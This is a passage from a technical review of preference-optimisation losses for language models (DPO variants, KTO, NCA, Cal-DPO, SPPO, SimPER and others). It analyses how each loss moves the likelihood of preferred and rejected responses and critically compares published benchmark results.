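The gate also keeps the loss from saturating. Suppose the preferred log-probability has risen by 5, the rejected one has fallen by 60 and the gate is 0.08. The shared weight is 0.0015 under DPO but about 0.28 under the gated loss, so the preferred response still receives a substantial push. The push against the rejected response is 0.08 × 0.28, or about 0.02, which is also larger than under DPO. The gate therefore weakens the push against the rejected response relative to the push towards the preferred one, but doesn't always make it smaller than under DPO.

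The experiments on Pythia 410M, with Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, measured changes from the SFT model in log-probability:

| Loss | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

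Gating reduced the margin by about 40%, and the smaller margin alone probably accounts for much of the improvement. IPO, which has no gate, reached the same margin with only a small fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. At that margin, the gate adds about 2 to the log-probability of preferred responses and 6 to that of unrelated responses. DPO-Shift had little effect here, though it had a large effect on perplexity with Llama 3 8B.

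With the gate, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two data sets. The evidence on answer quality is more limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts. The threshold τ also needs tuning to the model and the data. After a longer SFT stage, a gate with τ = 0.03 barely activated on Pythia 410M, and the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 5.4. The gate uses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

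### A floor under rejected tokens

A gate stops pushing, but it doesn't bring back probability that a rejected response has already lost. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add a term that does. They argue that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so heavy suppression can damage grammar and formatting that good answers also need. Their loss has three parts and no reference model. Let Δ be the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's:

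L_SLIME = −λ_w · (average log-probability of y_w)

+ λ_l · average over tokens t of y_l of [softplus(−log π_θ(t) − δ)]^p

+ λ_d · max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s))

The first part is a likelihood term. The second part sets the floor, using softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of max(0, z). With the defaults δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, the bracket contributes 0.04 for a token of probability 0.9, about 21 for one of 0.01 and 76 for one of 0.001. The third part widens the gap and has no effect once Δ reaches m_h = 1.5. When the two responses are equally likely per token, the floor and the push against the rejected response balance at a token probability of about 0.016.

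The floor applies equally to useful tokens and mistakes. If a rejected solution contains a wrong number that the model has learned to avoid, the floor pushes that number's probability back up.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, SLIME scored 5.49 to DPO's 4.92 with Llama 3.2, 5.93 to 5.30 with Qwen3 and 6.15 to 5.15 with Gemma 3. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult prompts with a baseline's, DPO did better with Llama, and SLIME was slightly ahead with the other two. When they removed parts of the loss on Gemma 3, the likelihood term proved the most important:

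| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the likelihood term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Exponent p = 2 instead of 2.5 | 5.76 | 11.2 |
| Exponent p = 3 instead of 2.5 | 5.66 | 12.7 |

A small change to the exponent lowered the MT-Bench score about as much as removing the floor did. Either the floor works only in a narrow range of settings or the scores vary by several tenths of a point by chance, and we cannot tell which from a single random seed. Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but Afanasyev and Iov list seven settings that need tuning.

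### Rescaling the two gradients

None of these losses uses the gradients to set the weight ratio, although the gradients determine which ratios work. Reward calibration, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, measures the gradients during training. The ratio at the centre of the good range is r_c = ‖b‖/‖a‖. If the loss's current ratio is r = d_w/d_l, the method multiplies the preferred response's gradient by √(r_c/r) and the rejected one's by √(r/r_c). The ratio of the two weights then equals r_c, and their product stays the same. The value of the loss doesn't change, so the method works with most preference losses.

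In the two-parameter example, DPO has a ratio of 1 and the centre is 2, so the factors are 1.41 and 0.71. In the same units as before, one step now raises the preferred log-probability by 0.28 instead of lowering it by 0.6, and lowers the rejected one by 0.57 instead of 2.4. The margin grows by 0.85 instead of 1.8.

Measuring the gradient norms over all parameters would take a lot of computation, so Chen, Wu and colleagues use only the output layer, or the last of the small adapter layers when training only those. They smooth the ratios with a running average, and the amount of smoothing made little difference. Training Mistral 7B with adapters took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and full training of Pythia 410M took 59 minutes instead of 50.

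Their most striking result is on Mistral 7B, where calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44. DDRO, a loss that scores each response separately, improved even more. The individual scores are revealing:

| Benchmark | DPO | DPO, calibrated | DDRO | DDRO, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 11.66 | 30.31 | 11.66 | 30.26 |
| BBH | 29.12 | 44.83 | 29.12 | 44.78 |
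| MuSR | 41.53 | 41.67 | 35.71 | 41.40 |
| ARC | 22.70 | 60.92 | 22.70 | 60.84 |
| MATH | 2.93 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 2.63 |
| GSM8K | 37.60 | 38.21 | 0.00 | 38.13 |
| Average | 24.26 | 36.44 | 16.53 | 36.34 |

The uncalibrated DPO scores on MMLU-Pro and ARC are close to what random guessing would give, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and ARC questions usually have four. DPO and DDRO also have identical scores, to the second decimal, on three benchmarks. This is unlikely for working models trained with different losses, but it would happen if both models were broken and always chose the same option.

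However, DPO's other scores don't fit a complete collapse. Without calibration, DPO still solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, which matches the runs that didn't collapse to within the margin of error, whereas DDRO solved none. Nearly all of DPO's 12-point gain comes from MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC. An evaluation fault, or scores from different checkpoints in one row, would explain this pattern better than likelihood displacement. Whether the run or the measurement failed, the gain doesn't show what calibration adds to a working DPO model.

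The other runs give a better estimate of calibration's effect. On Mistral 7B, five losses already worked without calibration, and adding it changed their averages by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. All seven calibrated losses ended between 36.20 and 36.44, which suggests that the choice of loss hardly mattered at the low learning rate of these runs. On Qwen2.5 7B, calibration raised DPO's average by 0.48 points.

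The gains are more convincing on Pythia 2.8B, where uncalibrated DPO did lower the likelihood of the preferred responses. Calibration raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0 to 37.1 and SimPO's from 32.6 to 37.0, with a standard error of about 1.4. When DeepSeek V3.2 judged open-ended answers, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 71% against the baseline, compared with 51% for a loss that already kept the two responses apart. Calibration seems to help where the gradients are badly balanced and to do little elsewhere.

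### Changing the divergence behind the loss

The DPO loss comes from an objective that measures drift with the KL divergence, but other measures lead to losses of a similar form. An f-divergence compares two distributions using a function f of the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. If t_w and t_l are the probability ratios of the two responses and f′ is the derivative of f, the derivation of DPO now leads to

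L = −log σ( β · f′(t_w) − β · f′(t_l) )

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set two conditions on f. First, f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so that the optimum gives every response some probability and the derivation works. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but they prove that this is unnecessary.

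The second condition is that f must not have its minimum below t = 1. The loss contains only the labelled responses, so it would be the same if the penalty for drift covered only those responses. Under such a penalty, the best model moves probability to an unlabelled response with a higher reward, and each labelled response ends at or below the value of t where f is smallest. For the KL divergence that value is 1/e, or about 0.37, so the log-probability of each labelled response falls by at least 1. Much larger falls are common in practice, so this argument can explain only a small part of them. Meeting the condition removes this guaranteed fall but does not ensure a rise.

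Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1:

L_SquaredPO = −log σ( β · { ℓ_w · e^(−ℓ_w) − ℓ_l · e^(−ℓ_l) } )

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a β that grows for any response whose probability falls. The scores that replace the log-ratios are very uneven:

| Log-ratio | Score in DPO | Score in SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.37 |
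| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2.7 |
| −3 | −3 | −60 |

The score peaks at a log-ratio of 1, so the loss pushes a preferred response back down once it is more than e times as likely as at the start, which rules out large gains in the likelihood of expert demonstrations. On the rejected side, a fall of only 3 in log-probability reduces the pair's weight to 0.002 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.43 under DPO. The loss is practically zero when the preferred log-probability has fallen by 20 and the rejected one by 30, so it doesn't penalise a joint fall, but mainly prevents one by stopping training before it can happen.

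Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, in *SquaredPO*, their conference slides, report how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training on TL;DR:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Longer training made DPO's results much worse, but not SquaredPO's. However, SquaredPO's 51% win rate against the starting model is almost no improvement, as one would expect from a loss that stops after small changes. DPO's best result was barely better, so the experiment shows that SquaredPO protects against overtraining on a task where neither loss improved the model much.

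### Changing the training step or adding a third response

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep the loss but compute its gradient at slightly shifted weights (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*). In their analysis, this slows the growth of the most likely token. Full sharpness-aware training nearly doubles the computation, but shifting only the output layer's weights adds almost none.

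*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a penalty on the answer the reference model generates by always choosing the most likely token. The penalty applies only while the trained model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. The method, which shares the abbreviation DPOP with DPO-Positive, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.4, compared with 41.8 for DPO, but it requires generating an extra answer for every prompt and searching over three penalty settings.

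## Scoring each response separately

DPO has one target, the margin, and two probabilities that can move to reach it. A pointwise loss gives each response its own target, so training pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down whatever the gap between them. The simplest version uses the log-ratios ℓ_w and ℓ_l of the two responses:

L_pointwise = −log σ(βℓ_w) − log σ(−βℓ_l)

With β = 0.1, this loss separates the three outcomes that DPO scores the same:

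| Change, preferred | Change, rejected | DPO | Pointwise, preferred part | Pointwise, rejected part | Pointwise, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.948 |
| −20 | −30 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.049 | 2.176 |
| +15 | +5 | 0.313 | 0.201 | 0.974 | 1.176 |

The total loss is lowest when the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. It is higher than at the start when both have become less likely.

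A loss that scores each response separately needs a zero point, because the log Z(x) in each response's optimal log-ratio, r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), no longer cancels. The designer has to choose a replacement for that term.

### KTO and feedback without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. They took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In that theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. For a response with log-ratio ℓ, the loss is

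λ_D · [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))] if it is good

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))] if it is bad

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. To estimate it with little compute, KTO matches each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative result with zero. If training makes good examples more likely only by making all text of that kind more likely, z₀ rises too. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a good response with a log-ratio of 10 has a loss of 0.27 when z₀ is 0 and 0.45 when z₀ is 8.

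The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, set λ_D to 13.33, and still got a better Llama 7B model than they did by using DPO on all the pairs.

KTO keeps pushing up the likelihood of a good response after it has passed the reference point, but more and more weakly. The push also weakens as the response falls far below that point, so a good response whose log-probability has fallen by 50 gets less than 3% of the initial push. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a good example to which the model gives a very low probability may be mislabelled. But it also gives KTO little protection against a large fall in a good response's likelihood.

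Their own tests suggest that this protection is not what makes KTO work. They trained a Zephyr 7B model on UltraFeedback after SFT and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0% |
| DPO | 40.0% |
| KTO | 53.5% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0% |
| KTO with the curve −log σ | 42.5% |

The last version uses the same logarithmic curve as the simple pointwise loss, so its gradient grows as a good response becomes less likely. This version lost most of KTO's advantage.

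### NCA and the source of a response

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) derives its zero point from a classification problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine a single response that came, with equal chance, from the reference model or from the RLHF optimum. The probability that it came from the optimum is

π_opt(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) + π_opt(y|x)] = σ( log [π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] )

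To answer correctly, the trained model must get the log-ratio itself right, since there is no second response to compare. For a preference pair with a certain label, the loss becomes

L_NCA = −log σ(βℓ_w) − ½ log σ(−βℓ_w) − ½ log σ(−βℓ_l)

The first term raises the likelihood of the preferred response. The other two lower the likelihood of both responses, because the reference model could have written either. The opposing effects on the preferred response cancel where σ(βℓ_w) = 2/3, or βℓ_w = ln 2. With β = 0.1, NCA therefore raises the preferred response's likelihood until its log-ratio reaches 6.9, and lowers it if the log-ratio goes higher. The outcome (+15, +5) has an NCA loss of 1.54, which is worse than the 1.39 at the start.

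Chen, He and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a set of pairs for reasoning tasks, and averaged eight benchmarks in reasoning, coding and maths:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The preferred responses became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO. Only the larger model had gone through SFT on UltraInteract's preferred responses, so part of NCA's large gain on the smaller model may have come from teaching it what that SFT would have taught. On the larger model, NCA added just 1.6 points, and its main benefit was avoiding DPO's 6.2-point drop.

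NCA's advantage disappeared on chat data. Chen, He and colleagues also built InfoNCA, which extends DPO to several rated responses and still depends only on differences between them. After training on UltraFeedback, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA scored 7.52. The researchers recommend NCA for maths and coding, where good responses are rare and staying close to them matters, but think DPO may be better suited to general instructions.

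### Fixed targets in Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, state the two targets outright. They give every preferred response a reward of ½ and every rejected one a reward of −½, and require each log-ratio to equal the reward divided by β:

L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + (ℓ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ℓ_l + 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. The logistic term has no β and adds at most 1 to either response's weight, while the squared terms each contribute 10 at the start of training. Cal-DPO is therefore almost entirely a regression of the two log-ratios onto their targets. IPO also uses a squared distance, but it sets a target only for the gap between the log-ratios.

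The squared terms push harder on whichever response is further from its target. If the preferred log-ratio is −2 and the rejected one is −4, the weights are 14.1 and 2.1, a ratio of 6.7. Once the preferred log-ratio passes its target of +5, its squared term pushes it back down.

Cal-DPO's target omits Z(x), so it can be unreachable. Suppose half of the reference model's probability belongs to responses with a reward of ½ and the other half to responses with −½. The better half can at most double its probability, a gain of 0.69 in log-probability, yet the target is a gain of 5, which would make each of these responses 148 times as likely. A model can come close to that only by memorising the texts in the training set. Xiao and colleagues' argument that their loss and RLHF share an optimum given enough data requires rewards shifted so that Z(x) = 1, and rewards of ±½ generally don't meet that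 condition. For an expert demonstration that the model would almost never write, a gain of 5 may instead be far too small.

When Zephyr 7B was trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' average log-ratio fell below zero with DPO but kept rising with Cal-DPO, as intended. DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. CPO, which uses an ordinary likelihood term, reached 33.1%, so the second target added little on this benchmark.

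### Targets from win rates in SPPO

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) replaces the fixed rewards with measured ones. In each round, the current model π_t writes several responses to every prompt, and a judge model estimates P(y), the chance that response y beats another response from π_t. The loss for one response is

L_SPPO = ( log [π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η · (P(y) − ½) )²

(*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, prints the square on the last bracket alone. Minimising that version would drive the probability of every sampled response towards zero.)

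SPPO takes its target from the RLHF optimum, with the win rate P(y) as the reward and 1/η in place of β. The log-ratio should equal η · P(y) − log Z(x), but SPPO replaces log Z(x) with the constant η/2. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced SPPO, notes that the constant helps only when it is close to the true log Z(x).

The approximation of log Z(x) can be inaccurate. If better responses always beat worse ones, the win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With η = 10, the true log Z(x) is then 7.7, not the assumed 5. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of +2, although its log-ratio at the exact optimum would be −0.7.

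SPPO handles near-ties well. It gives a response that wins 51% of the time a target of +0.1, whereas Cal-DPO treats that response as a clear winner. The two methods have the same targets when the win rates are 1 and 0 and η = 1/β. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the estimated win rate's distance from ½ is uncalibrated, and adjusts that distance according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

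The losses differ most in how they treat a preferred response whose likelihood has moved far from its starting value. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes that likelihood up, as a multiple of its initial push, with β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and Cal-DPO's small logistic part omitted. A negative number means the loss pushes the likelihood down.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Simple pointwise loss | KTO | NCA | Cal-DPO |
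|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.3 | −3.0 |

### Anchored preference optimisation

Every loss so far assumes that the preferred response deserves to become more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), make this a choice that depends on the data. One version, APO-Zero, is for preferred responses better than what the model writes. Gorbatovski and colleagues give its loss as

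L_APO-Zero = −σ(βℓ_w) + σ(βℓ_l)

Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), APO-Zero's loss is KTO's loss on a pair with z₀ = 0 and equal weights, minus a constant. The KTO ablation that removes z₀ therefore also tests APO-Zero's formula. In that ablation, the Zephyr model scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 49.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 53.5% and 52.6% for full KTO and 40.0% and 44.1% for DPO. KTO kept most of its gain over DPO on GSM8K without an estimated reference point.

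The other version, APO-Down, is for a model that already writes better responses than the preferred ones in the data:

L_APO-Down = σ(βℓ_w) − σ(β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l))

The first term pushes the preferred response down, and the second keeps it ahead of the rejected one. At the start, their effects on the preferred response cancel, so only the rejected response is pushed down. As the margin grows, the second term's effect weakens and the preferred response falls too. At β = 0.1, the loss is −0.11 for the outcome (+5, −5), −0.61 for (−20, −30) and +0.09 for (+15, +5), so the outcome where both responses have become less likely now has the lowest loss.

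APO-Down suits data like those of Geng and colleagues, whose preferred responses came from weaker models than the one being trained. It is only partly pointwise, because the second term of its loss contains the margin. A developer also has to know whether the preferred responses are better or worse than the model's own, and a data set may contain both kinds.

### Density-ratio losses

Another group of losses comes from density-ratio estimation, which estimates how much more often one source produces an item than another does. Here the sources are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, π_w and π_l. The group includes DIL, a family of losses derived from imitation learning, and DDRO (direct density ratio optimisation), which also works on unpaired examples.

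One member of the DIL family, DIL-BCE, is the simple pointwise loss with β = 1. It trains a classifier to tell preferred from rejected responses, with the log-ratio as the classifier's score. The best classifier gives a response the probability π_w/(π_w + π_l) of being a preferred one, which means that

π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)

The earlier example with three quality levels shows what this demands:

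| Quality | Reference model | π_w/π_l | Probability DIL-BCE aims for | DPO optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| medium | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| high | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

DIL-BCE's three target probabilities add up to 1.33, so no model can meet them all. The targets are consistent if the rejected responses are sampled from the reference model, because the reference probability and π_l then cancel, leaving π_w as the target.

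DDRO reaches the same end point under a different assumption. Apart from a constant, its loss is

L_DDRO = −ℓ_w − log(2 − e^(ℓ_l))

and its minimum is at π_θ/π_ref = 2π_w/(π_w + π_l). If the reference model is an even mixture of the two distributions, this again gives π_θ = π_w. DDRO then aims at the distribution of the preferred responses, just as SFT does, and has the same drawback when those responses are mediocre.

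Chen, Wu and colleagues derived the weights for the whole group. Once the preferred response's probability is above the reference level, the weight pushing it up shrinks under DIL-BCE, stays constant under DDRO and the variant DIL-UKL, and grows in proportion to that probability under DIL-LSIF. The weight pushing down the rejected response shrinks quickly under all of them. Under DDRO it drops from 1 to 0.003 when the rejected log-probability falls by 5, which is a small change for a long text, and training is then close to SFT on the preferred response.

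### SimPER, a loss without tuning parameters

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed both the reference model and β. With p_w and p_l for the average token probabilities of the two responses (geometric means, as in ORPO), their loss is

L_SimPER = −p_w + p_l

Each p is the inverse of the response's perplexity. The weights are d_w = p_w/n_w and d_l = p_l/n_l, where n_w and n_l are the token counts. When the rejected response's average token probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the push against it shrinks to a tenth, so SimPER weakens the push at low probability without a gate. But the push on the preferred response also weakens if that response becomes less likely. In a pair with p_w = 0.3, p_l = 0.6 and equal lengths, the weight ratio d_w/d_l is only 0.5.

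SimPER sets no target for either response and doesn't fix the overall level of their probabilities. Its loss is −0.1 when (p_w, p_l) is (0.6, 0.5) and also when it is (0.3, 0.2). Both probabilities can fall together, but neither can go below zero, so a gap of 0.1 requires a p_w of at least 0.1, whereas DPO puts no such lower limit on p_w.

The measured curves match this. SimPER still made the preferred responses less likely on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but by less than SimPO did at any setting that Xiao and colleagues plotted. After training on UltraFeedback, a Llama 3 8B model scored 51.0% on GSM8K with SimPER and 31.5% with SimPO. Dropping the division by length lowered SimPER's score to 44.3%, and adding a reference model lowered it to 45.2%.

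The theory behind SimPER is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues argue that, without the division by length, the loss approximately minimises the total variation distance between the model and the preferred responses, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That distance is smallest when the model reproduces the preferred distribution. But the loss without length division is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the largest π_w − π_l. SimPER's formula has no tuning parameters, but the developer still chooses the learning rate and the length of training. With no reference model in the loss, these largely determine how far the model drifts.

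### Separate targets, shared parameters

A pointwise loss has no margin in its formula, but the gradients of the two responses remain coupled, and the loss still controls only their weights. KTO (with its default settings), NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero, DIL and DDRO all start by weighting the two responses in a pair equally, so their first step goes in the same direction as DPO's. In the two-parameter example, equal weights give a ratio of 1, which is outside the good range of 1.6 to 2.5, and this first step makes the preferred response less likely.

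The losses differ from DPO only after the log-ratios have moved and the weights have adjusted. Large steps can still overwhelm this adjustment. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, KTO lowers the likelihood of good examples along with bad ones.

DDRO can err in the other direction, by raising the likelihood of both responses. In the two-parameter example, its weight ratio enters the good range once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 0.26 and reaches the top at a fall of 0.56. If the gradients stayed the same, the rejected response would stop falling at that point while the preferred one kept rising. If the gradients later changed in a way that lowered the top of the range, both responses would rise until the weight ratio was back within it.

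Chen, Wu and colleagues found such a mismatch when they trained Pythia 2.8B with DDRO. The weight ratio was visibly outside the good range, and the run did not show the intended pattern, in which the likelihood of the preferred response holds steady or rises and that of the rejected response falls. They conclude that giving each response its own term in the loss does not guarantee that their likelihoods will move separately. In their main example of a DIL-BCE run, the weight ratio stayed well inside the range.

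DDRO still had the highest benchmark average of the nine uncalibrated losses on that model, at 29.6, compared with 28.3 for DIL-BCE and 26.9 for DPO. Each average has a standard error of about 0.6. When Chen, Wu and colleagues added reward calibration, DDRO's average fell to 28.3, while the other eight averages rose.

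## How the losses compare in tests and in released models

Most results so far come from papers that propose a loss and compare it with DPO. Each paper uses its own starting model, data and settings, so gains are hard to compare between papers. Gorbatovski and colleagues put eight losses through the same procedure and searched for good settings for each, using about 651 GPU-days in total.

### Eight losses under one procedure

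In the main comparison, every run used SFT and then preference training. For general instructions, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat and then on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For maths, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on worked solutions and then on 53,000 pairs from UltraInteract. They also trained the smaller Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result.

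Four of the losses are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and the odds-ratio part of ORPO, without its likelihood term. The pointwise losses are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), which uses ORPO's log-odds but gives each response its own term. With β = 1, the preference part of ASFT is

−log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

where p is again the average token probability.

All scores in the table are percentages. The summary column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the one in the test set. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and the maths column averages six test sets.

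| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
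| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

No loss clearly beats DPO. On the 8B model, ORPO leads it by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. SimPO leads it by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is larger, with the pairwise ones averaging 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 more on Arena-Hard. The weakest pairwise loss beats the strongest pointwise one on both. The order was the same on Mistral 7B, with smaller gaps. On the 3B model, the two types were half a point apart on AlpacaEval 2, and on summaries nearly every loss won over 90% of the time.

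Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the type of loss, pairwise or pointwise, matters more than the score inside it. DPO uses the log-ratio and ORPO the log-odds, yet their results are close. The researchers also tried two other scores in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, which gives the cleanest evidence because only the type changed. On the 14B maths model, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points with one score and by 0.9 with the other. On the 7B model, both leads were about 0.3 points or less.

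The reported p-value of 0.014 is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the p-value is 1/70 because the actual split gives the largest difference. The test treats the losses as interchangeable and ignores chance variation between training runs. For the 14B maths model, the best β for Cal-DPO was the smallest one tried, so smaller values might have narrowed the gap. The gap in maths also depends on difficulty. Cal-DPO scored slightly higher than DPO on GSM8K (87.6% against 87.3%) but lower on the harder MATH500 (51.2% against 54.7%).

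### Prompt-specific biases as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the average score that a model gives all the responses to one prompt, which can differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to which response is better. Suppose the preferred response scores +3 and the rejected one +1. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.127, the same as for scores of +1 and −1. The simple pointwise loss is 1.36 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, so training with it still reduces the shared offset of 2, although the pair is already in the right order.

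Removing such offsets uses some of the model's capacity. According to this account, a model facing a very hard task has too little capacity to remove them, and both types of loss do equally badly. On an easy task, it has enough capacity to remove them and still learn the preferences. Pairwise losses should therefore do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and Gorbatovski and colleagues place the 8B model on UltraFeedback in this range.

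The researchers tested this on a toy problem with 2,000 made-up prompts and a network of one to eight hidden units. Without offsets, all the losses ranked responses equally well. When they added 0.9 to both scores on half of the prompts, pairwise losses ranked responses clearly better at three hidden units, but the gap disappeared with more than four. In the real 8B models, too, more of the variation in scores was between prompts after pairwise training, but the results for the 3B models were mixed.

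The account fits the tuned language models less well than the toy problem, where β was fixed at 1. The best β for Cal-DPO on the 8B model was 0.0003, which sets its target log-ratios at +1,667 and −1,667. If the log-ratio has fallen by 100 for the preferred response and by 150 for the rejected one, their weights are 3,533 and 3,033, a ratio of only 1.16. At their best settings, NCA and APO-Zero have ratios of 1.07 and 1.03, close to DPO's constant 1. For changes of this size, the pointwise losses do little to raise or lower the two likelihoods together.

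A second difference, which could matter more if margins reach several hundred, is how hard each loss keeps pushing on pairs that are already well separated. If a preferred response has fallen by 250 and the rejected one by 750, DPO at its best β has reduced the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.18, and IPO has reached its target. NCA's two weights have changed by only about a tenth, so it pushes almost as hard on this pair as on one it still has in the wrong order. Gorbatovski and colleagues also mention continued pushing on easy pairs, and at the tuned settings this seems the more plausible part of their explanation.

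These settings also limit what the comparison can show about protecting the preferred response, because the targets of the pointwise losses in the table are practically out of reach. NCA stops raising a response when its log-ratio reaches ln 2/β, which is 2,310 at the chosen β. The search included values of β up to 0.05, which would lower that point to 14, but smaller values did better on AlpacaEval 2.

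### Whether a more likely preferred response means a better model

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) measured both likelihood and answer quality. "Direct alignment algorithms" is the paper's term for DPO and similar losses. The researchers trained two instruction-tuned Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. During training they recorded the average log-probability per token of preferred responses in held-out pairs. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

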